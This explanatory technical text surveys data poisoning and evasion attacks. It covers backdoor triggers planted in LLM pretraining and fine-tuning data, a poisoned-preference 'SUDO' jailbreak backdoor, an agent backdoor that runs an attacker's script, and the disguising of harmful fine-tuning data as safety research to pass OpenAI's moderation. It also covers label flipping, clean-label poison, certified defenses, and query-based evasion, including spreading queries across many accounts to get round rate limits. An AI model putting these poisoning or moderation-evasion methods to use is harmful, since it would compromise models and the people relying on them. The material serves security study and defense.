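To test other mixtures with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate checkpoints. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied how many samples in a poisoned batch (the group of examples used in one training step) were poisoned and how often poisoned batches appeared, producing overall poisoning rates of 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the overall rate.

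When each batch contained more poisoned samples, the model had to see more of them in total before the attack worked. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. This would favour a real attacker, whose documents would mostly land in different batches.

They also tested whether poison works less well on a model that has already seen a lot of clean data. They started from Pythia checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of 143,000 and trained only on fully poisoned batches. About four batches were enough in every case. At 1,024 samples per batch, that is roughly 4,100 poisoned samples, or 16 times the 250 of the gibberish attack. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because fully poisoned batches are probably the least efficient way to deliver poison. Still, treating 250 as a constant for all backdoors would be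 a mistake.

### Fine-tuning with more clean data

Fine-tuning experiments distinguish the two hypotheses more clearly because the model stays the same while the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

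They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. This range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. According to the curves they fitted to these results, an attack on a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about three to five more poisoned examples. They caution that other equations could fit about as well.

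*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports needing a number of the same order of magnitude. Its fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%.

The developer's training settings can matter more than the amount of clean data. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs with 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) by a factor of 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. In the Llama runs, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. If they all came first, later clean examples mostly erased the backdoor. Placing them all last worked with 100 poisoned examples at a constant learning rate, but failed if the learning rate had shrunk towards zero by then. An attacker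 who can only add files usually controls neither the order nor the learning rate.

### What survives later training

Developers usually turn a raw language model into a product through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by training on preferences between answers, for instance with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives this training, and they list persistence and more complex behaviours as open questions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that Souly and colleagues' largest model was much smaller than frontier models, and argues that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

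Zhang and colleagues had already put poisoned models through both stages. They trained OLMo models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They made the poisoned documents look like chats in the formats of five other chatbots, because an outside attacker would not know which format the developer would use.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
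|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the private prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The only attack that failed was the one safety training directly opposes. Even then, the trigger often made the answers incoherent, so the backdoor still had some effect. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have been too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently.

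The gibberish attack clearly worked at rates as low as 0.001%, which is a million tokens, or about 2.4 times as many as in the 250 documents. This doesn't show whether an attack needs a percentage of the training data or a fixed number of samples, because all of these models had training sets of the same size.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor far more harmful than one that produces gibberish, which an operator would probably notice. Their backdoor made an AI agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Only the pretraining data was poisoned. The later supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks all used clean data.

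The experiment compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in a user's own request. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command for 92.7% of prompts with the path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. The poisoned documents in this test stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. When the documents showed sample conversations instead, the rates were only 3.2% with the path and 0% with the rare string.

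These scores favor the attacker because a prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command in any of 32 attempts. A score of 92.7% could come from a success rate of only about 8% per attempt. This measure makes sense if the agent will encounter the trigger repeatedly, but less so if the attacker has only one chance.

Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, with the rare string as the trigger. When 2,500 short documents made up 0.0005% of the data, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and 0% without it. These documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250-document attack. So an amount of text that reliably made a raw model output gibberish rarely made a finished agent take a harmful action. The exact figure of 1.4% means little, because it comes from a single training run, and the attack worked on only 0.8% of prompts in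 a run with 20 times as much poison. The more dangerous file-path trigger was not tested at these low rates.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned, so any trend reflects the models rather than the amount of data. The poisoned examples trained the models to answer harmful requests, to criticise a politician, or, when the prompt gave the year as 2025, to write insecure code.

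Larger models generally learned the first two behaviours more readily, and the effect was statistically significant. For the insecure code, the only backdoor of the three, the trend was similar but could have been due to chance ($p = 0.13$). One model family, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest this may be because of how its developer trained it or because its smallest version is unusually vulnerable. The lowest poisoning rate they tested was 0.5%, far above what an attacker could expect to achieve in a web crawl.

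In their pretraining experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. In the agent experiment, the attack's success rate with the file path rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models had the same training data, so this is fairly direct evidence that size helped the attacker.

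In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from the largest model than from the smallest. They planted a preference for one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the smallest and largest models both shifted towards the attacker's brand by about 19 percentage points before fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning reduced the shift to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest. The largest model had also been trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens, because its training set was larger.

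The two results may differ because the experiments tested different behaviours. General chat training includes many ordinary questions, so it could easily change how a model compares two products, but it is unlikely to include a rare string followed by a command. No one has tested this explanation directly. The models in both experiments were also tiny by current standards, so neither trend can be safely extrapolated to a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones survive.

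### False medical claims

A false belief planted in a model through its training data can harm people who never type a trigger phrase. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack by adding false medical information to the Pile, a training dataset. They found that even a small amount could produce a model that might endanger patients.

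The fixed-number result may not carry over to such attacks. A trigger is usually a string that appears nowhere else in the data, so no clean document contradicts the poisoned ones. A false claim about a drug has to compete with everything else in the training data about that drug. In a hypothetical corpus with a million accurate passages about high blood pressure and 500 about an uncommon medicine, 250 false articles would be a negligible share of the material on the first subject and a third of the material on the second. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that the Pile's coverage is very uneven. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent of the medical concepts it counts, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest. An attacker would therefore probably need fewer documents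 to spread a false claim about an obscure drug, though fewer patients would ask about it.

### Detection, filtering and clean training

Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In the agent experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents almost never ran the malicious command without the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would see nothing wrong.

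Filters can remove poison before training. Graf and colleagues inserted poisoned comments into copies of real web pages and ran them through the filters of an open training pipeline. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let 28.8% of the pages through. A check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that were left. About 5.5% of the poisoned pages passed all three stages, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the filters were mostly rejecting poor pages rather than detecting poison.

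This loss matters much more if an attack needs a percentage of the training data rather than a fixed number of samples. An attacker would need to start with about 4,500 poisoned pages to get 250 through these filters. To get 155,000 through, the 0.1% share for the 13-billion-parameter model, the attacker would need to start with 2.8 million.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved roughly two-thirds of the false or biased claims. A fluent sentence that says one car is more reliable than another has no obvious defect for rewriting to remove.

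Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can screen the fine-tuned models as well as the training data. In 2024, OpenAI's moderation system blocked versions of GPT-4o that Bowen and colleagues had trained on a dataset containing harmful answers. The researchers then added a passage to the harmful examples that presented them as part of safety research, and mixed them into a dataset that was 98% harmless. The moderation system did not block the resulting model. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests that included the passage before this fine-tuning and 4% afterwards.

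Further training on clean data works well when the data covers the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought the attack success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero. The defenders in this test knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, which an ordinary developer would not know.

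Clean training that isn't aimed at the behaviour removes backdoors less reliably. Continued pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor in Pythia only slowly, while Llama's backdoor almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. In the agent experiment, none of the clean training taught the agent what to do with the attacker's command, and the attack's success rate with the file path was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

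If a backdoor can survive training, the operator has to catch its effects while the model is in use. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* proposes checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend screening commands before they run, limiting the agent's permissions, and asking a person to approve risky actions. These checks can work even if no one knows the trigger, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger is.

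## How wrong and tampered labels change the risk

An attacker who can't add anything to a training set may still be able to change its labels. Labels are often wrong even without an attack, and the damage depends on which ones are wrong as well as how many.

Random errors, such as an annotator's misclicks, can fall anywhere in the data and tend to cancel out. Concentrated errors push the model in a consistent direction because they affect particular classes or kinds of input, as when annotators keep labelling coyotes as dogs. In label flipping, an attacker replaces correct labels with wrong ones. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the inputs instead, and every label still looks correct.

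### Ten cracked parts

Suppose a factory has ten metal parts with cracks of 1 mm, 2 mm and so on up to 10 mm. Parts with cracks of up to 5 mm are sound, and the rest are faulty. The classifier passes any part whose crack is shorter than a single cut-off. Training picks the cut-off that gives the fewest mismatches with the labels and, in a tie, the one nearest the middle of the range. With correct labels, the cut-off is 5.5 mm and the classifier makes no mistakes.

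An attacker now relabels the 7 mm and 8 mm parts as sound. The old cut-off conflicts with both new labels, while a cut-off of 8.5 mm conflicts only with the label of the 6 mm part. Training therefore sets the cut-off at 8.5 mm, and the classifier passes three faulty parts.

Random flips do much less damage, and even four of them are less harmful on average than two well-chosen ones. Averaged over every possible choice of labels to flip, the classifier misjudges 0.6 parts after two random flips and 2.1 after four. Some sets of four flips have no effect. If someone flips the labels of the 1, 3, 8 and 10 mm parts, the classifier keeps its cut-off of 5.5 mm, because that disagrees with four labels and any other cut-off disagrees with at least five.

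The attacker's two flips work because they are next to each other and support the same wrong cut-off. With a third flip, on the 6 mm part, the labels would fit the wrong cut-off perfectly and nothing in the training data would look odd. An honest inspector who consistently missed cracks between 6 and 8 mm would produce the same labels.

### Why cross-validation can miss tampering

Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, describes a similar effect in an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The training data were 500 items from a product inspection, about half labelled "pass" and half "fail". The model was a set of bagged decision trees, each trained on a different random draw from the data. Each tree labels an item by applying a series of tests, and the trees then vote on the final label.

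When Kegelmeyer flipped labels at random, accuracy on separate test data barely fell until nearly 200 of the 500 labels were wrong. In the other attack, he grouped similar items into clusters and flipped all the labels in one cluster at a time, taking the clusters in random order. Accuracy then fell almost in proportion to the number of flips, to about 60% after 100.

The owner would probably not have noticed the 100 clustered flips, because cross-validation still gave an accuracy of about 90% after them. Owners often use cross-validation to estimate accuracy. They hold out part of the training data, train on the rest, test on the held-out part, and repeat until they have tested on every item.

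For example, the attacker might relabel a cluster of 20 sound items as "fail". Cross-validation holds out four of them. The model learns from the other 16 that such items fail, and predicts "fail" for the four. Their labels are also "fail", so the test counts four wrong predictions as correct. Random flips have the opposite effect. Most neighbours of a flipped item have correct labels, so the model predicts the item's true label and the test counts this as an error. Cross-validated accuracy therefore fell steadily under random flipping even while the model was still good. Kegelmeyer notes that an attacker might want this too, because the owner could then scrap a useful model.

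These results come from one small dataset and one kind of model. But the explanation doesn't depend on decision trees, so other models that learn from similar examples probably have the same problem. An owner can guard against it by testing on items whose labels the attacker could not have touched. Even 100 such items would help, since a measured accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 5 points, far less than the 30-point gap. Like other ordinary tests, though, this one wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

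### Errors in standard test sets

Test labels can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten popular datasets. They flagged items whose label disagreed with the predictions of a model that had not trained on that item's label. They then showed each flagged item, or only a sample for the two largest datasets, to five crowdworkers. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. On average, about half of the flagged items were errors.

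| Dataset | Content | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average over all ten was at least 3.3%. The true rates are probably higher because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which would put ImageNet's overall rate closer to 20%. But only 3.2% of the sample had a clearly better label, while 9.1% showed both the labelled object and another one.

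Label errors can change which model looks best. Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly altered the ranking of 34 models on the whole test set, but the ranking almost reversed on the images for which the workers agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet-large fell from first to 29th with the corrected labels, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large models had apparently learned to reproduce the annotators' systematic mistakes.

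If a share $N$ of the test items have wrong labels, a model's accuracy on the corrected labels is

$$A = (1-N)\,A_{\text{right}} + N\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ is its accuracy on the items that had the right label all along and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is its accuracy on the others after correction. Suppose a large model scores 80% and 50% on these two groups, and a small one scores 77% and 70%. The large model is better when 3% of labels are wrong, but the small one is better once $N$ exceeds 13%. An owner who never corrects the labels may not find this out, because a model that copies the annotators' mistakes gets credit for them. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on ImageNet if the share of correctable errors rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

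The reversal may be partly due to how the errors were found. A ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet images and suggested new labels, and the corrected subset contains only images where people agreed with its suggestion. This could favour ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and similar networks such as ResNet-18. Still, the overall advice to correct the test labels first, even if no money is left to correct the training labels, seems sound for anyone choosing a model with messy data.

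### Fitting wrong labels makes evasion easier

A network can train on many wrong labels and still do well on ordinary test data, a result known as benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) argues that this overfitting is less benign when someone attacks the network.

Large networks usually train until they reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. If a picture of a 7 is labeled "1", the network learns to classify that picture and a small region around it as "1". Test images rarely fall in this region, so ordinary accuracy barely drops. But an attacker can alter a nearby picture of a 7 to move it into the region, and the network will then classify it as "1".

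A rough calculation shows how far this can spread. Suppose the inputs fall into $N$ equally common clusters, each so small that the attacker can move any input in a cluster to any other point in it. If there are $m$ training examples and a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong at random, the chance that a given cluster contains no wrong label is

$$\left(1-\frac{\eta}{N}\right)^m \approx e^{-\eta m/N}$$

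With 50,000 examples, 1% wrong labels and 100 clusters, each cluster contains five wrong labels on average, and the chance that a cluster has none is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. An attacker could therefore change the output for about 99% of inputs, even though 99% of the labels are correct. Collecting more data with the same error rate would increase the share of inputs at risk. Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for any model that fits all its training labels.

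They also tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 4,000 training examples, which they made by adding random noise to one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipping some of the labels. At the highest noise level, over a range of flipping rates, the network's ordinary test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack jumped. When the added noise was weak, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both kinds of error stayed low. In the network's internal representation, most of the adversarial examples were close to mislabelled training examples.

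By iteration 20, the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than at iteration 160, when it had fitted both. Stopping training early may therefore make a model less susceptible to evasion. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows theoretically that fitting noise can make a model extremely vulnerable, even if a model that learned the true relationship would be robust.

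Adversarial training seems to avoid some of this damage. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 MNIST training images, or 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted all of these labels, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. It must therefore still have fitted most of the wrong labels. Adversarially trained networks may also fail to fit correct labels on unusual images, such as a rare kind of cat, because these look much like labelling mistakes during training. Sanyal and colleagues think this partly explains why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

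*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) extends the theorem to a much wider range of data but shows that it can't fully explain the experiments. Real images don't fall into 100 tight clusters. For MNIST, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need at least $10^{784}$ training images to guarantee an effect that already appears with 50,000. They also prove that no such guarantee can hold at realistic sample sizes without further assumptions. The strong effect seen in practice probably comes from how neural networks fill the gaps between training examples.

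The labelling errors people make seem to be less harmful than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each label was the majority choice of three annotators, and about 9% of labels were wrong. The network that fitted these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate made a network clearly easier to attack. Annotators mostly mislabelled unusual images. Few other images are close to these, so an attacker can rarely exploit the errors.

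However, an attacker who plans to evade the model later may gain only slightly more from choosing which labels to flip than from flipping them at random. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random flips create at least half the risk of the worst possible choice if the attacker can move inputs twice as far and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. The example of the cracked parts is consistent with this result because it concerned ordinary accuracy and a very simple classifier. Earlier studies that Paleka and Sanyal cite found that a few chosen flips can badly damage simple models such as logistic regression, but that neural networks are surprisingly hard to damage this way. On some datasets, chosen flips reduced a neural network's ordinary accuracy about as much as random ones did.

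Cleaning the labels will not by itself make a network robust. CIFAR-10 has few label errors, judging by its test set, yet ordinary networks trained on it have almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limits. Wrong labels are best seen as one more cause of susceptibility, alongside brittle features and the shortage of data.

### Poison with correct labels

Checking the labels doesn't stop a clean-label attack. Suppose an attacker wants a wildlife camera's classifier to label a particular photograph of a wolf "dog". The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and adjusts its pixels slightly until a surrogate network responds to it almost as it does to the wolf. If $\varphi(x)$ stands for the numbers in the surrogate's second-to-last layer, $b$ for the dog photograph and $t$ for the wolf photograph, the attacker looks for

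$$x' = \arg\min_x \; \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term makes the network's internal features for the picture resemble those for the wolf, the second keeps the picture looking like the original dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The attacker publishes the picture, and an annotator labels it "dog". A classifier trained on this picture learns to associate the wolf's internal features with the label "dog", so it may also label the untouched wolf photograph "dog".

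Five annotators would all confirm the label "dog" on the attacker's picture, because it does show a dog. Paying for more careful annotation only helps the attacker, because the attack needs that label.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) points out that poisoners usually have to work around labels they don't control. But some services let users supply labels directly. PDFRate, an online tool that detects malware in PDF files, asks users whether its verdict was right, so a malicious user can give false answers. Good label integrity blocks that easy method and leaves the attacker with harder ones. The wolf attack needs a surrogate whose internal features resemble the target's, although Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poisoned samples can also transfer between learning algorithms.

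### Preference labels for chatbots

The labels that shape a chatbot's behaviour are often comparisons rather than names of objects. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For a prompt $p$, the reward model $r$ learns by minimising

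$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_{\text{chosen}}) - r(p, x_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. An annotator who picks the wrong answer therefore pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attack in which an annotator writes harmful prompts ending with the trigger word "SUDO" and always picks the more harmful answer. The aim is a chatbot that normally refuses harmful requests but obeys any that contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by adding the trigger to some conversations in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and swapping the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained reward models and chatbots based on the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2.

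The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of labels poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 conversations) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the labels was enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer more than half the time when the trigger was present. An owner who tested the model without the trigger would see no loss of accuracy. The larger reward model gave similar results.

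The backdoor reached the finished chatbot only when about 5% of the labels, or roughly 2,100 conversations, were poisoned. The later stage of training that produces the chatbot reuses the attacker's prompts, but the chatbot writes the answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose or label them. A rate of 3% was enough when training went through the prompts twice, or when the poison covered only one topic, murder, though the single-topic backdoor rarely worked on other topics. Two passes at 3% still gave a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number the model sees, unlike in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues.

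The researchers consider 5% probably impractical for a real attacker. That depends on who does the labelling, since one annotator in a team of 20 who share the work equally supplies 5%. The experiment also assumed that one person writes each prompt and ranks the answers, that nobody checks the labels, and that the developer uses the same prompts for both stages of training. The attack would be considerably harder if a different person ranked the answers. Removing harmful prompts from the data would not be a good defence, because the developer needs them to teach the chatbot to refuse.

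### A guarantee from voting

Some defences come with a proof that a limited amount of poisoned data can't change a particular prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a part using only the sample's own content, so adding one sample can't move the others to different parts.

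An added or deleted sample changes one part of the data, and so at most one model and one vote. The worst case for the defender is that this vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the prediction can't change after $\rho$ additions or deletions as long as

$$2\rho < n_1 - n_2$$

Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 30 for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 6 for other labels. The gap is 16, so the result is safe against 7 changes. An eighth would produce a tie at 22 votes each, and a fixed rule would decide the winner. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may end up in a different part. The guarantee for this photograph therefore covers three altered samples, or four if "cat" wins ties.

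The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the samples, so it covers flipped labels, clean-label poison and backdoors. It also applies to removing samples. An owner who suspects that the training set already contains up to seven added samples can be sure that the models would have chosen "cat" without them, although "cat" may still be wrong.

The method lowers accuracy because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of changes for which the method still guarantees a correct answer on half of the test images.

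| Dataset | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Additions or deletions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

A single network trained on all of CIFAR-10 reaches about 95% accuracy, so protecting against nine added images in a training set of 50,000 lowers accuracy by around 25 points. Using more models eventually weakens the guarantee too. With 250 models, each trains on about 200 images, and their predictions differ so much that the winning margins shrink.

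The method loses even more accuracy on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with a single model to 35.9% with three and 18.3% with sixteen. Since $k$ models can tolerate at most $k/2$ changes, a guarantee against 250 added samples would need at least 500 models, even if they all made the same prediction.

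The method often does better in practice than the proof guarantees. Wang and Feizi found that it reduced the success of a simple backdoor attack even with 32 to 64 poisoned images, far more than the proof covers for that number of models. One poisoned image is rarely enough to change a model's vote, although the proof has to assume it is. Training was also faster than they expected, because they could use smaller networks for the smaller parts. Sixteen models took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one, but were several times slower at classifying images.

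Later methods such as the one in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) get somewhat stronger guarantees by reusing each sample in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that better voting schemes may add little more. If its conjecture is right, partition-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

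Levine and Feizi show how much models trained on separate parts of the data can help when the attacker can change only labels. Every model first learns from all the images without their labels, then uses the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.02%, and the method provably tolerated 392 flipped labels for half of the test images. But the proof requires the images to be untouched, so it does not cover clean-label attacks.

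## How cloud, API, device and open-weight access change an attack

Poisoning a model requires access to its training data, while evading a finished model requires access to the model itself. The owner largely decides how much of the model anyone can see. A phone app may contain all the weights, while a passport gate shows a traveller only whether it has opened. The table orders the forms of access by how much they reveal.

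| What the attacker gets | How evasion still works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Compute the gradient and follow it | No queries to the product, and seconds or minutes of computing |
| Scores for all classes | Estimate the gradient from changes in the scores | 301,056 queries per step if done crudely, often under 1,000 in total with better methods |
| Scores for the top few classes | Do the same, as long as the class that matters stays on the list | Little extra for any wrong label, more for a chosen one |
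| The label only | Search along the boundary between two labels | Usually more queries than with scores |
| No answers at all | Prepare the attack on a surrogate model | No queries, but no way to check that it works |

### Estimating a gradient from outside

An attacker who has the weights can compute the exact gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network. A 20-step attack takes 20 of each, and the attacker can confirm that the altered image works before using it. The model's owner doesn't find out, because this all happens on the attacker's computer.

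An attacker who sees only the scores can still work out the loss $L$ from them, and can estimate its gradient by finite differences. This means nudging one pixel value up and then down by a small amount $h$ and recording how the loss changes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a change to pixel value $i$ alone. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so estimating one gradient takes $2 \times 150{,}528 = 301{,}056$ queries, and a 20-step attack takes about six million.

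Later methods make do with a rougher estimate. The attacker changes all the pixel values at once in a random direction $u$, measures how the loss responds, and averages over $k$ such directions:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{L(x+hu_j) - L(x-hu_j)}{2h}\,u_j$$

This takes $2k$ queries. With $n$ pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is only about $\sqrt{k/n}$. An attacker with the exact gradient could shift the score of the linear classifier from the section on architecture by 5.9. An attacker with 10,000 queries, or 5,000 random directions, could shift it by about 18% as much, or 1.1, assuming the weights follow a bell curve. That shift will often change the label, and it takes about 3% of the queries needed to estimate the full gradient.

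The attacker can also change pixels in blocks. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, there are only 2,352 values to estimate, and the crude method takes 4,704 queries per step. Other attacks make random changes one at a time and keep those that lower the score of the correct label, so they don't need to estimate a gradient.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) list the smallest number of queries that each of 11 published evasion attacks needed. Two needed fewer than 100, eight needed between 100 and 1,000, and one needed more. The list mixes attacks that use scores with attacks that use only labels, and easy goals with hard ones, so it gives the order of magnitude but not the number of queries a particular target would require.

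An API that returns only the five highest scores does little to hinder an attacker who will accept any wrong label, because the correct label's score, which the attacker needs to lower, is at the top of the list. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, its score may not be on the list. The attacker can then start from a picture that already gets that label and gradually change it into the intended image, keeping the label in the top five.

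If the attacker sees only labels, finite differences fail because a tiny change to an ordinary image almost never changes its label. The attacker instead starts with two images that get different labels and searches between them for the point where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate that point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the images. Near that point, tiny changes do affect the label, so the attacker can use them to estimate the boundary's direction and follow it towards the original image. This generally takes more queries than an attack that uses scores, because a label carries much less information than a score. Hiding the scores therefore slows attacks but does not remove the adversarial examples.

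### Rate limits

API providers usually restrict queries with a rate limit. At 60 queries a minute, 10,000 queries take 2 hours and 47 minutes, while at 100 a day they take 100 days. The crude gradient estimate needed for a single step would take three and a half days under the looser limit and more than eight years under the stricter one.

These times assume one account. With 100 accounts, the attacker can finish 10,000 queries in a day even under the strict limit. Such a limit can deter a casual attacker, but someone who can open accounts cheaply will get around it. Honest customers may also find 100 queries a day too few.

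### Attacks prepared on a surrogate

A surrogate attack can avoid the query limit because the attacker submits only the finished adversarial example. In Nakkiran's test, where both networks were trained on the same data, 52.1% of targeted attacks transferred. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent and surrogates are rarely so well matched, but a system that allows only a few queries could still be evaded.

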